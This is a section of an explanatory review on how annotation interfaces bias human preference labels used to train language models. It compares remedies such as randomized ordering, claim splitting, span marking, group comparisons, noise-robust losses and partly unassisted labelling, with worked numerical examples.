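Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. How closely people checked an AI agent depended on their trust in it, the importance of the task, time pressure and the possible consequences. The researchers advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may reflect fatigue. They also recommend letting users say whether they are refusing one action or the agent's whole approach, which a single "deny" button doesn't record.

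## Ways to reduce interface effects, and how well they work

A developer can try to prevent an interface effect by changing the screen or the task, correct it after collecting the labels, or measure it by collecting some labels another way. Researchers have tested some of these remedies much better than others.

| Best evidence so far | Remedies |
|---|---|
| Comparison with another design | Random order, equal effort for accepting and rejecting, splitting answers into claims, marking passages, comparing groups |
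| Proofs, simulations or tests on models | Position terms, losses that allow for random errors |
| In use, without a comparison | Judging before seeing a suggestion, keeping some annotators unassisted, publishing screenshots |
| Only proposed, or barely tested | Hiding earlier votes, an "unsure" button, repeated items and timing records as corrections, a second interface for part of the dataset |

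### Changing what annotators see and do first

Randomizing the order of responses is the easiest remedy, and Stack Exchange's switch to random order is one of the better tests of it. Randomizing stops one response from always having the better position, but the developer still has to log the order and fit a position term to recover the true gap between responses. Neither randomizing nor this correction removes a bias towards length or formatting.

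**Hidden votes and sources.** Hiding earlier votes should stop people from following the crowd. Dev and colleagues suggest that question-and-answer sites could hide an answer's score and its author's reputation until a visitor votes, or delay voting, but say both ideas need testing. Their estimates support hiding reputation in particular, because ordinary regression understated the effect of an author's gold badges on votes by a factor of 1.6 to 2.2. They also describe a game in which people judged 400 pairs of images without seeing votes or rankings. The images' scores on Reddit predicted those judgements poorly, though the players may have had different tastes from Reddit's voters. Hiding votes and reputation would deprive visitors to a public site of a useful guide to quality, but paid annotators don't need that guide.

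Chatbot arenas hide the models' names until after the vote. Hiding the source of a suggested label seems to achieve much less, since people in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment followed suggestions about equally whether or not they knew AI had made them. A developer has to hide the suggestion itself to remove its influence.

**Asking for a first judgement.** In *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026), annotators for the language-learning company Duolingo decided what short sentences in 11 languages revealed about the speaker, such as age or diet, before anyone considered a model's answers. A senior expert then checked a random selection of labels and some of the cases where annotator and model disagreed. The researchers chose this order partly to reduce anchoring on the model's answers, but did not compare it with showing those answers first. GPT-4o had also helped the researchers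 refine the annotation guidelines, so a model could still have influenced the labels through them.

The closest randomised test is Zhi and colleagues' essay experiment, in which starting without a chatbot helped people who had 30 minutes but not those who had 10. Making a first judgement without AI help may therefore help annotators only if they have time to do it properly.

Having an expert review the items where annotators and a model disagree can also bias the labels toward the model. With yes-or-no labels, every label the expert changes becomes the model's answer. Suppose annotators get 100 of 1,000 items wrong, the model gets 150 wrong, and their mistakes are unrelated. They disagree on 220 items. A perfect expert who reviews all of these fixes 85 of the annotators' errors, and the model then scores 86.5 per cent against the final labels, close to its true accuracy of 85 per cent. But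 if the expert wrongly sides with the model in a third of the 135 cases where the annotator was right, the model scores 91 per cent. In either case, the 15 items that both annotator and model got wrong stay mislabelled, and only a random audit could find them.

**Equal effort.** When one answer requires extra work, people tend to choose the other. Beck and colleagues took this idea from survey research and tested it in their experiment on emissions figures. Dropping the requirement to type a correction reduced one kind of error but increased the other, and neither this change nor a bonus clearly improved accuracy. Dropping the requirement also means that someone else has to give the developer the right figure.

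A developer could instead make people type the figure whether they accept or reject the suggestion, though the experiment did not test this. But extra work doesn't guarantee independent judgement. The students in Berzak and colleagues' study had to delete a mark beside every word they approved, and their labels still favoured the parser whose output they started from.

An "unsure" button gives annotators an alternative to guessing. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (Shi, 2026) lists a 2017 interface for comparing clips of simulated agents that had separate keys for a tie and for "can't tell". There is little evidence on how such a button affects comparisons of chatbot answers. Few annotators used the "don't know" button in the 2022 hate speech experiment, but judging one tweet is easier than comparing two long answers.

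If annotators earn a fixed amount per item, choosing "unsure" may also be the fastest way to get paid. A developer would need to watch how often each annotator chooses it and decide what to do with the "unsure" answers. Dropping those answers removes many of the hardest comparisons from the training data.

### Splitting answers into claims

Annotators who skim long answers may judge them by position, length or formatting. In *DxHF*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tried to make comparison easier by using GPT-4 to split the sentences in each answer into short, single claims. Another model fades claims that seem less relevant to the question, and lines connect similar claims in the two answers. Annotators can still read the full text.

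In the main test, 160 people recruited through Prolific each compared five pairs of answers with this interface and five with a plain one. Their choices matched the existing labels 66.3 per cent of the time with claims and 61.6 per cent without (p = 0.03). The gain rose to 6.4 points when the researchers excluded people who reported full certainty. Each comparison took an average of 18 seconds longer with claims.

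If those figures hold and people's errors are independent, the claims interface needs about half as many labels as plain comparison to tell which of two answers is better. It would then save time overall when a plain comparison takes more than about 18 seconds.

The estimate is uncertain, however, because the study used only ten pairs of answers. The "correct" choices came from Anthropic's early preference dataset, and some are probably wrong. The researchers left out pairs whose lengths differed by more than 30 words, so we can't tell whether a list of claims makes a longer answer look better. They also left out questions that required specialist knowledge, where annotators may need the most help.

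Claims can introduce their own interface effect. All annotators see the same faded text, so if the model fades an important warning, many of them may miss it. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the models behind the display could bias people's choices. They also found that the interface brought people's choices closer to the consensus and count this as a benefit, but shared highlighting could have the same effect even when the consensus is wrong.

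In a follow-up with 36 people, accuracy was 66.7 per cent with the full interface, 65.7 per cent without the links and 63 per cent without the fading. Each figure comes from only 108 judgements, so the differences could easily be due to chance. The researchers don't recommend the interface for judging tone, style or coherence. One participant warned that a person could analyse the claims without forming an impression of the whole answer.

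### Marking the passages people dislike

In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), four annotators compared pairs of long answers. As well as choosing the better answer, they marked the passages they liked or disliked and ticked their reasons. This took 455 seconds per pair, compared with 419 for the choice alone. The increase was only 9 per cent, probably because annotators had to read both answers carefully either way.

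Llama-3.1-8B, which wrote the answers, then revised them, fixing one disliked span at a time. Each revision produced a training pair in which the newer version counted as better. These pairs don't depend on a choice between the left and right answers, so position bias can't affect them directly.

The researchers trained Llama on different kinds of pairs, and four people compared the resulting models' answers. The table gives the models' Elo ratings, which predict how often one model will beat another in such a comparison.

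| Pairs used for training | Number of pairs | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | — | 1383 |
| Two answers, with people's choice | 277 | 1465 |
| Original answer and first revision | 277 | 1525 |
| Original answer and final revision | 277 | 1612 |
| Each revision and the one before it | 1,303 | 1634 |

The best span-trained model should beat the model trained on plain choices about 73 per cent of the time, with a wide 95 per cent interval of about 51 to 81 per cent. Differences among the three span-trained models could be due to chance. In a footnote, CH-Wang and colleagues compare the 9 per cent of extra time with a rise in rating from 1612 to 1634, but both of those models were trained on span marks. The gain over plain choices is larger, from 1465 to 1634.

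We can't credit all of that gain to the human marks, because the model's rewriting may have helped by itself. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have needed to test Llama revising its answers without human feedback. Training the model on the step-by-step revisions with DPO, a standard method, also sometimes caused it to break down. The researchers tested only this small model, so stronger ones may gain less.

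Annotators agreed moderately on which answer was better (a kappa of 0.47), but hardly at all on the exact spans and reasons. The researchers think annotators marked different things rather than contradicting each other, since no one had to mark every fault. Annotators marked an average of 4.7 disliked spans per answer and only 0.5 liked ones, so a model trained on these marks learns mostly from criticism. A form that asked for strengths first might produce different training data.

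When the researchers cut the 1,303 step-by-step pairs to the number in the other sets, the model still scored 1620. They suggest that annotators might need to mark only one or two spans per answer.

### Comparing groups and redesigning the screen

Annotators can also compare several outputs at once. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which ten people with experience of reinforcement learning judged clips of a simulated hopping robot. In the same 21 minutes, they produced 86.7 per cent more preferences by comparing groups than by comparing pairs. The error rate was 10.8 per cent for groups and 12.8 per cent for pairs. Robots trained on the group comparisons also scored higher on average, but with ten people the difference could be due to chance.

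The 86.7 per cent figure overstates the extra information. One decision about two groups produces as many pairs as there are clips in the larger group, so one mistake can affect several pairs. In simulations that fixed the number of preferences, group comparisons chosen by an algorithm gave worse results than single pairs. Those chosen by a simulated user exploring the clips gave somewhat better results, but the difference was not significant.

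People found the group interface harder to use, and Kompatscher and colleagues expect that it may not scale to language models. A person can watch several short clips at once, but has to read chatbot answers one by one. They also hid the reward model's predicted scores so that the scores wouldn't influence people's choices, which would be easy to do with language models too.

A redesign can also make labels less consistent. Gooding and colleagues gave a new interface to six trained annotators at Google who had spent six months choosing the best of five summaries. The interface, designed with the annotators' advice, highlighted every occurrence of a word they selected. Agreement fell from a kappa of 0.59 to 0.46. But the task had also changed, from picking one summary to ranking as many as the annotator wished, and everyone was new to the tool. Agreement was 0.52 over the last 100 items, so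 practice may have helped.

All the annotators said the highlighting was useful, including one who never used it. Gooding and colleagues suspect that some felt they had to praise the tool to keep their jobs. Usage records are therefore more reliable than annotators' opinions, but neither shows whether the labels improved.

### Repeated items and timing records

Researchers can estimate how often annotators make mistakes by showing them the same pair of answers twice. If each choice has an independent chance ε of being reversed by mistake, an annotator will choose differently the second time with probability 2ε(1 − ε). So if annotators choose differently on 18 per cent of repeated pairs, about 10 per cent of choices are reversed. Each repeat requires one extra label, and the estimate will be too low if annotators remember their first choice.

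Repeating a comparison with the answers in the same order doesn't reveal consistent biases, because someone who always picks the first answer will make the same choice both times. If the developer reverses the order the second time, that person will pick the other answer, which exposes the bias.

Timing records can identify annotators who answer faster than anyone could read, but not those who are slow and careless. Shi and colleagues, for example, excluded people who took less than 10 seconds per response. Gooding and colleagues also logged how often annotators changed their top choice before submitting, and found that the number of changes was significantly related to how much annotators agreed. A developer could use such a log to send difficult items to more people. They did not test whether doing so would improve a trained model.

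### Why losses built for random errors miss structured bias

Once a developer has an estimate of ε, a noise-robust loss can remove the average effect of reversed choices. One version is:

corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × loss(recorded choice) − ε × loss(opposite choice)] / (1 − 2ε)

*Provably Robust DPO* (2024) corrects the training loss for reversed labels. If every label has the same chance ε of being reversed, the average corrected loss equals the average loss on labels without errors. However, the correction divides by 1 − 2ε, which magnifies chance variation in the labels and makes training less stable.

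The correction pushes recorded win rates away from 50 per cent. With ε at 10 per cent, it raises a response's recorded win rate of 68.5 per cent back to the true rate of 73 per cent. But if two answers are equally good and a deadline makes the longer one win 62 per cent of the time, the same correction raises this to 65 per cent, as if slips had weakened a real preference for length. This makes the bias worse, increasing the unjustified gap in score from 0.49 to 0.62.

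Position bias in randomly ordered pairs looks more like random error, but no single value of ε fits it, because position changes fewer choices when one answer is clearly better. With a bias as strong as Copilot Arena's, ε would have to be about 23 per cent to restore a true score gap of 1 and 8 per cent to restore a gap of 3. A position term works for both gaps because it uses the recorded order.

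### Collecting some labels another way

A developer can measure an interface effect by randomly assigning some items to a second interface. The difference between the two sets of labels shows how much they depend on the design, but not which design is better. The dataset has to record which interface the annotator used for each label. Otherwise, combining the labels adds hidden context, an unrecorded factor that affects them.

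The company behind the Chinese social app RedNote uses a similar arrangement to check the models that score its AI search answers. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe a "blind" group of annotators who see only the query and the answer, and an assisted group who also see the scoring model's reasoning and evidence. Senior experts settle disagreements between the groups.

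The company keeps a blind group because annotators might trust the model's reasoning too much. Its finished scoring system matched experts' overall preferences better than two alternatives, but the systems differed in many other ways, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from using two groups. Using two groups also requires two sets of labels, and the experts never see errors that both groups make.

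Having annotators label a small sample without model suggestions costs less. Suppose a team labels 10,000 chatbot answers as harmful or acceptable. Annotators label a random 1,000 without suggestions and see a model's suggested label for each of the other 9,000. The team also records the model's labels for the 1,000 but doesn't show them to the annotators.

| | Without suggestions (1,000) | With suggestions (9,000) | Shift | 95% margin |
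|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled harmful | 30% | 36% | +6 points | ±3.0 |
| Same label as the model | 70% | 85% | +15 points | ±2.9 |

The first margin comes from the usual formula for a difference between two shares:

1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 / 1,000 + 0.36 × 0.64 / 9,000) = 0.030

The suggestions therefore raised the share labelled harmful by 3 to 9 points. The effect is larger in the second row because the suggestions changed labels in both directions, and these changes partly cancel out in the first row. Some people marked an answer as harmful because the model did, while others accepted an answer they would otherwise have marked as harmful.

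Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the smaller group. If the team had only 1,000 answers and left 100 unassisted, the first margin would be 9.5 points, too wide to distinguish a shift of 6 points from chance. The formula also treats the labels as independent, but labels from the same person tend to be similar. When planning their experiment, Beck and colleagues allowed for this by assuming 25 per cent more variance. The same allowance would widen the margin in the example from 3.0 to 3.4 points.

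If suggestions halve the time per label, leaving a tenth of the items unassisted makes the job take 10 per cent longer, but it also gives the team a test set that doesn't inflate the suggesting model's score. Annotators should preferably label this sample before seeing any suggestions, because Schulz and colleagues found signs that a model's influence can persist after the suggestions stop.

The sample doesn't show whether suggestions made the labels better or worse, so the team also needs some items with known answers. The team can't use the sample to correct individual labels, because the shift is an average. It also can't take the size of the shift from a published study. Schroeder and colleagues warn that crowdworkers may be unusually easy to influence, and that specialists or people with ties to the community under study might respond differently.

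### Documenting the interface

Shi argues that alignment research often treats the interface as an implementation detail. To describe interfaces more systematically, he compares six of them under five headings: how the system samples outputs, how it transforms them, how it displays them, what people can do before answering, and what form their feedback takes.

These headings could be a starting point for documentation, but they can miss choices that affect the labels. For Anthropic's early chat interface, Shi's table lists a binary preference and a choice between two responses. It omits the row of buttons for strength of preference and the fact that the researchers discarded the weakest preferences.

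A fuller record of the interface would include screenshots of every page, the exact question, the answer options and defaults, the rule for ordering responses, the source of any suggestions, any timers and the pay. Each label would also come with the interface version, the display order, any suggestion shown, the time taken and the original answer before it was converted to "chosen" and "rejected". Screenshots alone can't show how the software ordered the responses or what happened to ties.

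Documenting the interface lets other researchers add a term for position to a statistical model or reproduce the task on another screen, though it does not improve the labels by itself. These details are easy to save when the labels are first collected, but may be impossible to recover later. Companies may still want to keep their methods private, and they would have to remove details that could identify individual annotators.

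### If every interface steers

It may be impossible to remove every interface effect, because every label requires a question and a set of options. Even a plain screen can influence choices. In Burghardt and colleagues' experiment, people who saw two answers without scores tended to choose the last one. If so, developers should aim for an interface whose influence they can justify and document.

Whether a screen that draws attention to factual claims is justified depends on what the labels are for, as in Coyne's account of annotators' roles. Such a screen is easy to defend if annotators are supposed to find the more accurate answer, but harder if the developer wants to know which answer people would prefer in ordinary use, since users read whole answers, not linked lists of claims. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues went further and used training and changed wording to try to make people's choices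 fit the learning algorithm's assumptions.

Every interface has some influence, but some are still better than others. No developer could justify, for example, making annotators favor whichever answer comes first. When the right answers are known, developers can also test which interface leads annotators to judge more accurately.

A developer could also try several interfaces, keep the one whose labels suit the company, and justify the choice afterward. Beck and colleagues guarded against a similar temptation by registering their hypotheses and methods in advance. A developer could likewise record its choice of interface, and the reasons for it, before seeing any labels.
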